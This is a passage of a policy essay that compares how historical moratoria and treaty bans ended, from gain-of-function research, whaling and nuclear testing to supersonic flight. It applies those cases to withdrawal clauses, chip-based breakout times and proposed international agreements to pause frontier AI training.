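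Gain-of-function research changes a virus or bacterium to give it new or stronger abilities. Two groups made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, and the resulting alarm in 2012 led to a year-long halt on H5N1 work, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. A second halt began in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories. The government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Work under contract stopped, while the government asked scientists with grants to stop voluntarily, according to a question-and-answer sheet issued that November (U.S. Government, 2014). NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be affected.

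The plan for the pause on gain-of-function research funding gave an advisory board and a scientific conference six months to produce recommendations, then allowed three months to turn them into a policy. The U.S. Government (2014) committed to ending the pause once it adopted that policy, and aimed to finish in under a year. The pause lasted 38 months. Officials published general guidance in January 2017, but the health department did not issue its own review procedure until December. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause the same day.

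The pause could end once the government finished writing a policy, without anyone having to prove that the experiments were safe. This is probably why it ended at all. But it also left unsettled whether the research was worth the risk, and people resumed that debate more intensely after the COVID-19 pandemic.

In May 2025, following an executive order, NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and announced that it would suspend existing work, according to its *Implementation Update*. The White House then missed its deadline for a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that the delay had no practical reason.

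The policy finally appeared on 28 July 2026. It replaces a short list of regulated pathogens with seven kinds of dangerous outcome, such as making an agent spread more easily or evade vaccines (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). Federal money can't support research that meets the definition, and borderline projects can go ahead only if an independent body finds that they fall outside it (U.S. Government, *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy*, 2026). Agencies had 120 days, until late November, to publish their instructions. NIH kept the flagged projects on hold until those instructions and the review body were in place (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The field's earlier pause ended late, and this one turns into a permanent funding ban for part of the work it covered.

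### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent test ban treaty. President Eisenhower had at first offered to stop for one year. The talks stalled over inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that inspections would expose how far it had exaggerated its nuclear arsenal. The halt continued without a treaty, inspections or an agreed end date. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first.

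*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that both Eisenhower and Kennedy came under pressure at home to restart nuclear testing. Kennedy had promised to try every diplomatic route to a treaty before resuming even underground tests. The Soviet Union resumed first, announcing its decision at the end of August 1961 and beginning tests on 1 September. Within two months it had set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever.

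A series like that takes months to prepare. The United States answered on 15 September with a small underground explosion in Nevada, and Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. American tests in the atmosphere did not restart until the following April. The Soviet Union therefore gained an advantage by preparing its tests while the halt was still in force.

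The experience made some officials wary of informal halts. The State Department's *October 1961* lists a letter in which Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed returning to an "uncontrolled moratorium". But the renewed tests also spread radioactive fallout. *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a short history on the Atomic Archive site, credits public alarm about the fallout with forcing the negotiations that led to the 1963 treaty. That treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground.

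The temporary halt to above-ground nuclear tests collapsed after less than three years. The lasting ban was a separate agreement, which governments adopted openly and which still allowed them to test underground. Matthew Barnett's example of these tests as a temporary ban that became permanent is therefore only half right.

A better example for Barnett's argument came in 1992, when Congress stopped all American nuclear tests for nine months. Presidents kept extending the halt, and in 2003 Burr and Montford still referred to a "current nuclear test moratorium". By the 1990s, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the weapons laboratories, whose staff had the most reason to want tests back, were getting money for computer simulations and other ways to check old warheads without exploding them. This work kept the staff's skills in use.

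### Whaling after the 1990 review

The International Whaling Commission, a body of member governments, voted in 1982 to pause commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. Its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set all commercial catch limits at zero, with a comprehensive assessment of the effects due "by 1990 at the latest". Scientists lacked good enough data to set safe limits, and members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The amendments' wording implied that better science might allow limits above zero.

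The International Whaling Commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a method for calculating safe catches from imperfect data. The commission accepted the method somewhat late, in 1994, and has never used it. The commission's *The 'moratorium'* explains that members had agreed that an inspection scheme must also be in place before whaling resumed. They then argued for twelve years about how many observers to put on ships, how to trace whale meat, what to do about animal welfare and who would pay.

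In 2004, the commission's chairman proposed a compromise. The moratorium would end on a set date, whaling would take place only in national waters for the first five years or so, and inspectors would travel on most boats. Some governments objected to any link between completing the inspection scheme and lifting the moratorium. At least some of them presumably objected to whaling itself, so no inspection scheme would have satisfied them. Japan put its own version to a vote in 2005 and lost by 29 to 23. By 2006, the working group had given up.

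A simple majority cannot end the whaling moratorium, because changing catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes. In June 2006, the pro-whaling governments passed a declaration by 33 to 32 that called the moratorium "no longer necessary", according to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*. The moratorium stayed because they would have needed 53 votes to end it (Scoop's *Diplomacy maintains the status quo on whaling*). Japan tried again in 2018 and lost by 41 to 27, SBS reported. It needed 51 of the 68 votes cast.

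The three-quarters majority rule had protected whalers before 1982, because adopting the whaling moratorium also required that majority. The drafters of a pause could require a large majority to renew it and a small one to repeal it, though cautious governments would then be harder to persuade to sign.

Most governments that wanted to hunt whales found ways to avoid the moratorium on commercial whaling. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) describes how they did so. Norway formally objected at the start, so the moratorium never bound it. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with an objection and resumed whaling in 2006. Japan withdrew its objection but kept catching whales under a scientific exemption, then left the commission in 2019. It could return to commercial whaling that same year because it had kept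 its ships and crews working.

These exits also reduced the pressure on the commission to lift the moratorium. The few countries that cared most about ending it no longer needed the commission's permission to hunt whales, and the remaining members had little reason to reopen the question. A proposal to overturn the moratorium came up again in 2024, but its sponsor, Antigua and Barbuda, withdrew it and promised to pursue the matter at the 2026 meeting in Australia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in Peru*. Members instead voted 37 to 12 for a resolution supporting the moratorium, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*.

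### German reactors and human cloning

In the autumn of 2010, the German parliament extended the operating lives of the country's 17 nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension for three months and had the oldest reactors shut down during a safety review.

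The reviewers did not find that German reactors faced the dangers that had overwhelmed Fukushima. But public opinion had turned, and two weeks after the accident the Greens, who had opposed nuclear power since their foundation, won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold. In June 2011, parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The reactors shut down for the three-month moratorium never restarted. Because Russia had cut off most of its gas deliveries, Germany ran the last three reactors a few months past the deadline and closed them in April 2023.

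This looks like the case that opponents of an AI pause fear, in which a short halt becomes permanent, although Parliament decided on it in a new vote, openly and with wide support. The vote largely restored a phase-out that an earlier government had adopted in 2002. The three-month halt made the vote easier because people had already seen that the electricity supply held up with the oldest reactors off.

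The reactor owners were large companies with billions of euros at stake, but they could not stop the phase-out. They recovered some money. Courts found that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully in ordering one plant to stop in March 2011, and in 2021 the federal government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion over the phase-out. The owners have been dismantling the reactors and have shown no interest in restarting them, even as some politicians have called the phase-out a mistake.

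Human reproductive cloning, making a baby who is a genetic copy of an existing person, had no comparable industry to defend it. When Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories not to attempt it. An advisory commission recommended a law that would expire after three to five years, so that Congress would have to look at the evidence again. California passed a similar five-year moratorium, then made the ban permanent in 2002, before the moratorium expired.

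Congress never passed a federal ban on human cloning, because members couldn't agree on whether it should cover embryos cloned for research. Dozens of other countries did ban reproductive cloning, and nobody anywhere is known to have produced a cloned baby. Where reproductive cloning is legal, the law can't be the main reason. Cloning was still dangerous (when Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2018, most of the pregnancies failed), most people found the idea repellent, and infertile couples had other ways to have children. If cloning became safe, the moral objection would remain, and it would be hard to tell whether the original moratorium still had any effect.

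### Whether industry returns after repeal

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973, after test flights in the 1960s and 1970s had angered people on the ground, who heard the aircraft's shock waves as booms. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) states that the ban was never aimed at speed itself. Nobody could then say what level of boom was acceptable, and even in 1973 officials accepted that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

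That remark came close to setting a test for when the ban should end, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the condition had been met. The FAA asked for information on future aircraft in 1986, proposed noise limits for them in 1990, and withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research. The demonstration that the FAA now cites took place in February 2025, when the American company Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft at a height and speed that made the shock waves bend upwards before they reached the ground. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the ban's repeal within 180 days.

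The FAA missed that deadline as well. Repeal was due by 3 December 2025, and the agency published a proposal on 2 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA proposes new framework for supersonic overland flight*. The proposal would let operators exceed the speed of sound if any boom stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot at ground level. Concorde, the British and French airliner, produced nearly 2. DLA Piper (2026) describes a further step in August that eased environmental review for supersonic tests.

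This rule won't put passengers on supersonic aircraft soon. The FAA doesn't expect it alone to lead anyone to apply for certification of a new design, because limits on noise at take-off and landing are still missing. The agency estimates that the rule will save $2.4 million in paperwork, which suggests how small the existing industry is. The ban is probably not the only reason for that. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the ban, and Concorde lost its last routes in 2003 even though it was allowed to fly supersonic over oceans. Special permits for test flights allowed some research to continue under the ban, and Boom used one for its 2025 demonstration.

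Belgium adopted a law in 2003 to close its nuclear reactors by 2025, and parliament repealed it by a wide margin in May 2025. The repeal came too late for two more reactors, which shut before the end of the year. Their owner had planned for closure for two decades and had not arranged the fuel orders, safety upgrades and staff needed to keep them open.

Swedes voted in a 1980 referendum to phase out nuclear power, and parliament later set 2010 as the end date. In 2010, parliament decided instead to let companies replace old reactors. Sixteen years later, no replacement has started up, and the owners have closed four more old reactors. Wisconsin lifted its restrictions on new reactors in 2016 and has not gained a reactor since. Illinois did not fully lift its 1987 moratorium until January 2026, so it is too early to judge the result there.

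Lost skills are part of the explanation, but bans did not cause all of the loss. The United States never had a national ban, yet American companies started almost no reactors for three decades after the late 1970s, mainly because reactors had become expensive and demand for electricity had slowed. Builders in Georgia later finished two new reactors about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. France had stayed committed to nuclear power, but after a long gap in construction it took 17 years to build its Flamanville reactor. A long gap seems to destroy the ability to build, whatever the reason for it. Low electricity prices in the 2010s would also have discouraged new reactors in Sweden, even if builders had kept their skills.

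The halts that did little damage to their fields were short or narrow. Molecular biologists kept working between 1974 and 1976, and Soviet weapons designers were evidently still working in 1961. Where a halt emptied a field for decades, the work became legal again long before there were people to do it.

### Why some halts ended

Each of the halts that ended had a group that badly wanted to resume and had the influence to make it happen. Molecular biologists ran their own moratorium, virologists advised the agency that funded them, and the Soviet government could order a test itself. The halts that lasted mostly lacked such a group. There were few whalers and even fewer would-be cloners, and for most of the period since 1973 no company was ready to sell a supersonic airliner for flights over land. The effort to repeal that ban gathered pace once such companies existed. Germany is the exception.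 Its utilities were rich and well organised and had won a major concession only months before, but they could not keep their reactors open against the wishes of frightened voters. A strong industry seems to help a good deal in ending a halt, but not when the public has just watched a disaster.

Exit conditions mattered less than debates about AI suggest. The DNA halt had a clear one and ended promptly, but the gain-of-function pause had an equally clear one and ended more than two years late. Whalers met the scientific part of their condition in 1994, but members of the International Whaling Commission then wanted something else as well. An exit condition seems to work when the people who judge whether it has been met are willing to let the activity resume. Otherwise, they can always add another condition.

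Moral disapproval and substitutes tend to come together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. By the 1980s, most countries could do without whale oil and meat, and people more readily condemn a practice they don't need. Germans could replace nuclear power with coal, gas and wind, and passengers could take slower planes. Biologists who wanted to make human insulin in bacteria had no substitute for recombinant DNA. Nuclear testing had no good substitute in 1961 but had a partial one by the 1990s, and the second American halt to testing lasted far longer than the first.

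Eight cases are too few to settle any of this, because with five or six possible causes, almost any theory can be made to fit them, including the one in the last three paragraphs. How the cases are sorted is also debatable. The gain-of-function pause counts as a halt that ended if the account stops in 2017, but as something closer to a ratchet if it continues to 2026.

The well-known cases are a sample biased in both directions. A six-month halt that ended on time and had no lasting effect would probably be forgotten, so the famous cases probably overstate how often pauses become permanent. But they also leave out some lasting restraint, because some technologies are quietly dropped at the design stage. Nobody calls those decisions moratoria, and people later assume the technologies would never have worked. A halt that lasted also isn't necessarily a mistake. Many whale populations were near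 collapse in 1982, and many people who accept that the whaling commission broke the spirit of its 1990 review are glad that it did.

### How AI differs

The groups that would push to end a pause are much stronger in AI than they were in any of these fields, except perhaps nuclear weapons. In 1974, the biotechnology industry barely existed, and a few hundred scientists could agree on a halt among themselves. AI companies have hundreds of billions of dollars invested, and governments regard their work as vital to national security. A pause on frontier training therefore looks more like the nuclear test moratorium than the whaling moratorium, and more likely to end suddenly than to last forty years. Rivals could prepare in secret to resume, as the Soviet Union did, and their preparations would be easier to hide because a large training run produces no fallout or seismic signal.

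The German case suggests the opposite. If a pause followed an accident that killed many people, AI companies' money might have little influence, at least for a few years, and voters might be content to use existing models in place of new ones. The better the existing models were, the less most people would miss the next generation, though military planners might still want it.

Skills would probably survive a short AI pause. A company that could still sell and maintain existing models would have income and a reason to keep its engineers, as DNA laboratories kept their staff, and its data centres would not need dismantling as a closed reactor does. A pause that also stopped companies from running their models would be closer to the Belgian case, where the owner planned for closure and a later vote could not easily undo those plans. AI companies depend more on continual investment than a reactor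 that is already paid for, so their plans might change within months rather than decades.

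## Withdrawal clauses and exit from treaties

Japan resumed commercial whaling without winning a vote to lift the moratorium, by withdrawing from the whaling convention, as its terms allowed. Unlike a company bound by national law, a state can usually leave a treaty by giving written notice and waiting. The length of a worldwide AI pause would therefore depend partly on what happens when a member gives notice.

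The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the general rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a state can leave in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other members consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows members to leave only if they originally meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and they must give twelve months' notice.

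Unless the text provides otherwise, members can end a treaty for everyone only if they all consent, so a single member can block termination. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't end just because its membership has fallen below the number needed for it to come into force. A global AI ban could therefore remain legally in force after both the United States and China had left it.

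These rules don't stop a determined government. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes how states quit organisations whose founding treaties had no provision for leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization early in the Cold War. They all returned within a few years. Both sides agreed to treat the absence as a gap in participation, and some states paid part of the dues they had missed. An absence from an AI treaty would be harder to undo, because the returning state would still have any models it had trained in the meantime.

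### What a withdrawal clause contains

Withdrawal clauses typically set a notice period between the day a state announces its exit and the day its obligations end. Some treaties also bar states from giving notice during an initial period. The Paris climate agreement does both. Members could not give notice until three years after it came into force, and then had to wait another year to leave, so the first American withdrawal took effect only in November 2020. The United States rejoined three months later. When it gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year bar had long expired, so it was out within a year.

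Most treaties don't require a departing state to give reasons. According to Helfer, the usual notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Many arms control treaties, however, allow exit only if "extraordinary events" have put a country's "supreme interests" at risk, and the country has to describe those events. But the country decides for itself whether the events qualify, so the requirement mostly forces its government to defend the choice in public.

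*Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) explains that a state that withdraws from a treaty remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect. If a government secretly trained a forbidden model and then withdrew, other members could still hold it responsible for the training, but it would still have the model.

Withdrawing from a treaty, unlike cheating on it, is lawful and public. A state that follows the withdrawal procedure can then do what the treaty forbade without facing the treaty's own penalties, but the other members get a warning, which they would not get from a secret violation.

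### Why states write exit clauses

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A government that can leave if a treaty turns out badly will join more readily and may accept stricter obligations. But once the treaty is in force, members who think that a partner may leave next year have less reason to spend money on complying, and the partner can use the threat of leaving to extract concessions. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, got the changes it wanted, and cancelled the notice before it took effect. A member of an AI treaty could similarly threaten to leave unless the others raised the training limit.

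Making exit hard reduces these problems but creates others. Some governments that join will cheat if compliance becomes harder than expected and they have no lawful way out. Others, particularly half-hearted ones, will refuse to join. Keeping half-hearted governments out may be an advantage for most treaties, but an AI treaty needs every country that could train a frontier model.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains exit clauses and limited durations as deliberate responses to uncertainty. When governments can't tell how much each will gain or lose from a treaty, they may accept it for a trial period and renegotiate once they have seen how it works. One of Koremenos's examples is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy, among others, feared that it would hold back their civil nuclear industries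 and didn't want to commit to it permanently. The negotiators settled on 25 years, followed by a conference to decide whether to extend the treaty for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

A trial period might bring hesitant governments into an AI treaty in the same way. People who worry about permanence could fairly object that the 25-year treaty became permanent, but its members made that decision openly, after a generation of experience with the treaty, and each kept the right to withdraw.

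### Six treaties and how states left them

| Treaty | Notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | Statement of "extraordinary events" to all members and the UN Security Council |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Statement of "extraordinary events" |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | 6 months | Statement of "extraordinary events" |
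| Antarctic mining ban (1991) | 2 years | No exit until the 2050s, and then only if an agreed change has failed to take effect |
| Ottawa landmine convention (1997) | 6 months | Full explanation; exit can't take effect while the state is at war |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Expires after 10 years, with one extension of up to 5 |

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it 89 days later, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day was left. The other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The dispute made little practical difference, because North Korea already had a reactor, thousands of used fuel rods and a plant for extracting plutonium from them. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The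 Security Council then imposed sanctions, which did not stop the programme.

The ABM Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. Two days later, work began on a site for interceptor missiles in Alaska. Russia responded to the withdrawal by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear warheads that had never come into force. Chatham House's *The US and Russia* dates the decline of nuclear arms control between the two countries from Bush's decision.

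The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of deploying one, gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left on 2 August. On 18 August it tested a missile of the banned type. It could do so this soon because the treaty prohibited producing and flight-testing these missiles but allowed research on them, which the Pentagon had begun in 2017. An AI treaty that banned large training runs but allowed research on algorithms would similarly leave its members well prepared to start such runs soon after withdrawing.

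The five countries that left the Ottawa convention all border Russia, and each cited the Russian threat. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, and all five were out by the end of February 2026. Ukraine wanted to leave too, but under the convention a withdrawal can't take effect while the departing country is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several members objected. The wartime limit therefore kept Ukraine formally in the convention but didn't make it follow the rules. An AI treaty with the same limit would probably have the same problem, since a country at war has the strongest reason to want better military AI.

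New START, which capped deployed American and Russian long-range warheads at 1,550 each, ended without either country withdrawing. The two governments used the treaty's one permitted extension in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to respect the numerical limits for at least another year without the treaty's monitoring. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that President Trump told a journalist the offer sounded like a good idea, but that the United States had not formally replied.

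The Antarctic mining ban has no expiry date, although it is widely reported to expire in 2048. Until then, the countries that govern Antarctica can change it only unanimously. From 2048 any of them can call a review conference, but lifting the ban would need the approval of three-quarters of them, including all 26 that had a vote when it was adopted, and binding rules on mining would have to be in force first. If the conference agreed on a change that had still not taken effect three years later, a country could give two years' notice and leave, so the earliest exit would be around 2053. The United States insisted on this exit clause. No government has tested the arrangement, and it may have held so far because mining in Antarctica would be very expensive. Governments would be much more tempted to abandon an AI ban.

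### Notice and breakout time

A notice period is useful only if the other members can respond before the departing state has what it wants. This depends on breakout time, which is how long a state would need, after leaving or breaking an agreement, to obtain what the agreement forbade. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to lengthen breakout time. Its limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks increased the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its programme, and by 2022 American officials put its breakout time at weeks.

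For AI, the number of chips matters most. Suppose a treaty forbids large training runs but lets members go on running existing models. One country keeps 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, for this purpose, along with the engineers who look after them. In a large training run, each chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

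If the treaty copied the three-month notice of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the country waited until its exit took effect, the others would have about four months from the announcement to the finished model. If the country started training on the day it gave notice, it would have the model two months before it had legally left. (Failed runs and later fine-tuning would add to these times, while better algorithms would shorten them.)

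With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about nine and a half months, and with 1,000, nearly eight years. Cutting the country's stock from 100,000 chips to 1,000 gives the other members far more time than extending the notice period from three months to twelve. This works only if the country cannot buy or make more chips, so the treaty has to cover chip factories and exports as well as data centres.

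A long breakout time also delays a justified restart, which isn't usually a concern in arms control. Few people hope that countries will resume building the weapons they gave up, but many supporters of an AI pause want development to resume once it is safe. If the members have scrapped their chips, restarting takes years, whether the restart is justified or breaks the treaty. Keeping the chips makes the pause easier to reverse for everyone, including a government that wants to break it.

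### The MIRI draft

The most detailed exit terms for an AI treaty are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wrote in 2025. The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At the rate in the example above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

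The draft treaty has unlimited duration. A member can withdraw on the usual ground of "supreme interests" with twelve months' notice, but during that year it must hand over its monitored chips and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Inspectors would certify that it could no longer build dangerous AI. If it later tried to, the members could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that the duties on a departing member go beyond any they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. They cite the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but they accept that those sanctions failed.

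This clause allows formal reversal but tries to prevent effective reversal, since a government could leave the treaty but would not be allowed to resume developing AI. Members may keep their chips and run existing models on them, so a government that wants to train a forbidden model would lose that advantage by withdrawing openly. It would do better to cheat while still a member, or to expel the inspectors and start at once. Enforcement would then depend on how quickly other members noticed and whether they would attack a nuclear power's data centres. The legality of such an attack would also be contested, because the draft appeals to self-defence, which many lawyers think covers only an armed attack that has happened or is imminent.

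Terms that make a treaty hard to leave normally discourage governments from joining. The draft reduces this problem by making it unattractive to stay out. Members would not sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and could take Protective Actions against any country developing superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. This pressure might work on most countries, but it could not work on the United States or China before they had agreed with each other, because the coalition would have no power without them.

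The researchers considered scrapping AI chips altogether. A country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing models, and because they think inspectors could keep track of the chips. They also describe ways to make leaving harder still:

- switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips
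- chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences
- data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew

The terms for resuming development are much less clearly defined than the terms for leaving. Members would hold a review conference every three years. In the accompanying paper, the researchers suggest that members might lift the restrictions once there was a consensus, backed by several years of successful research, on how to make superintelligence safe, along with strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. The treaty itself does not include these conditions. Any amendment needs the consensus of an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore keep the limits in place indefinitely, even if its only reason was fear that the other would gain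 more from lifting them.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a different proposal in July 2026. *AI 2040* tells a story about Plan A, the deal the group would like the United States and China to make. Thomas Larsen of the project told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development would stretch over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Lifland, another member, names both Plan A and the MIRI draft as deals worth seeking during a pause.

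Plan A is meant to end, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, describes its stages. The two governments first locate an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit. They then gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people, and set these systems to work on making more powerful ones safe. In the story, superintelligence arrives in about 2040, though the contributor would accept a much longer wait if the systems advised it.

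The schedule reflects a belief that the deal can't last. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement collapses, as New START and the Iran deal did, and the race resumes. Another risk is that a government might have hidden 1.5% of its chips. The project calculates that a secret programme using those chips would need more than a decade to gain an advantage big enough to dominate a rival, but a smaller violation would take much less time. For a country with the equivalent of five million H100s, 1.5% would be 75,000, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days if they were all connected in one place.

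Plan A would deter withdrawal by letting each government destroy the other's AI chips, but only by losing its own. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one episode of the story, regulators disagree about a risky Chinese training method, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban it. The critic doubts that a government would give a rival power over much of its economy under those conditions. Radar can show a nuclear launch, whereas evidence of a dangerous AI project might consist of conflicting expert opinions. A country that relied less on AI could also gain an advantage if both sides lost their chips.

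The Plan A group replied that it had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and thinks even loose bargaining with full transparency improves on the present race. This answers the charge that Plan A would make things worse, but doesn't really address whether governments would sign. A dispute procedure would also affect how the pause ends, because the two governments have to agree each time they raise the ceiling, and nothing determines what happens if they disagree.

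### Whether a global ban would last forever

Helfer's counts show that states rarely leave treaties, which seems to support Bostrom's worry that a worldwide ban could become permanent. Between 1945 and 2004, states ratified multilateral treaties 32,021 times and withdrew 1,547 times, about once for every 21 ratifications. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost a member. The share was higher among older treaties, at 14% for those concluded in the first five years after the war.

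Helfer concludes nearly the opposite, that exit is a regular part of international life. Since 1975, a state had left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average. Many of these exits were routine, such as leaving an old labour convention when joining its replacement. The counts also exclude two-party treaties, such as the ABM and INF treaties, which end when one party leaves. An AI treaty with 150 members could still resemble a two-party treaty, because it would probably collapse if either the United States or China left.

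On that comparison, a permanent agreement looks unlikely. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, the INF Treaty 31 and New START 15. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) reports that over the past two decades the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated many arms control treaties, partly because some strategists found them too constraining. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A gives its own proposed agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would be about 6%, and the agreement would have roughly a 4% chance of lasting fifty years intact.

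Leaving a treaty can also require fewer people than repealing a law. *Rejoining Treaties* finds that historical practice supports an American president's power to withdraw from treaties alone. A statute that Congress had passed to carry out the treaty would remain in force, so supporters of a pause might want both a treaty and a statute. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that withdrawal harms a state's relations with the other members, who then ratify fewer agreements with it. A government that expected AI to decide its security would probably accept that harm.

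Some bans have lasted much better. No state has left the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Outer Space Treaty, and only North Korea has tried to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of their members had little use for what they gave up, or thought they were safer if their neighbours gave it up too. If governments came to see superintelligence as a weapon that would destroy its owner, an AI ban might last as well as these, and its length would then be a sign of agreement. Opponents have more reason to worry about a ban that persists after important members have stopped believing in it. Ordinary withdrawal clauses make this unlikely, but the MIRI draft's clause makes it more plausible, since a government that changed its mind would have to give up its chips and might face an attack. Even a thirty-year ban could do serious harm if AI would have been safe.

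Supporters of a pause have a different reason to worry about withdrawal clauses. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted missile defences, five countries left the Ottawa convention because they feared Russia, and New START broke down during the war in Ukraine. None of these governments left because the danger the treaty addressed had passed. In the worked example's terms, an ordinary withdrawal clause raises r, the chance that a pause ends when AI is safe, only a little, but it may greatly raise s, the chance that it ends when AI is not safe. An AI treaty with such a clause would be most likely to end during a crisis between its main members, when they would be least able to agree on how to resume development slowly.

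## How long AI restrictions have lasted so far

No treaty limits the training of AI models, so the evidence on how AI restrictions end comes from national rules and companies' own decisions. Every restraint in the table dates from 2023 or later, except American controls on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022.

| Restraint | Start | What happened | Time until the change | What undid it |
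|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | March 2023 | Ended in April 2023 | 4 weeks | OpenAI met the regulator's main demands |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | 15 months | An election |
| US rule on worldwide AI chip exports | January 2025 | Withdrawn in May 2025 | 4 months | An election and lobbying |
| US licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip in China | April 2025 | Relaxed in July 2025 | 3 months | Lobbying and trade talks |
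| US bar on selling H200-class chips to China | October 2022 | Relaxed in December 2025 | 3 years | Lobbying and a change of policy |
| Suspension of two Anthropic models | Summer 2026 | Access restored by late July | Several weeks | Unclear |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | Replaced in May 2026, before it took effect | 2 years | Lobbying |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | August 2024 | Postponed in 2026, before they took effect | About 2 years | Late technical standards and lobbying |
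| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | Dropped in February 2026 | 29 months | Rivalry |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Summer 2026 | Ended by 18 August, except for some work | 2 weeks | New safeguards |
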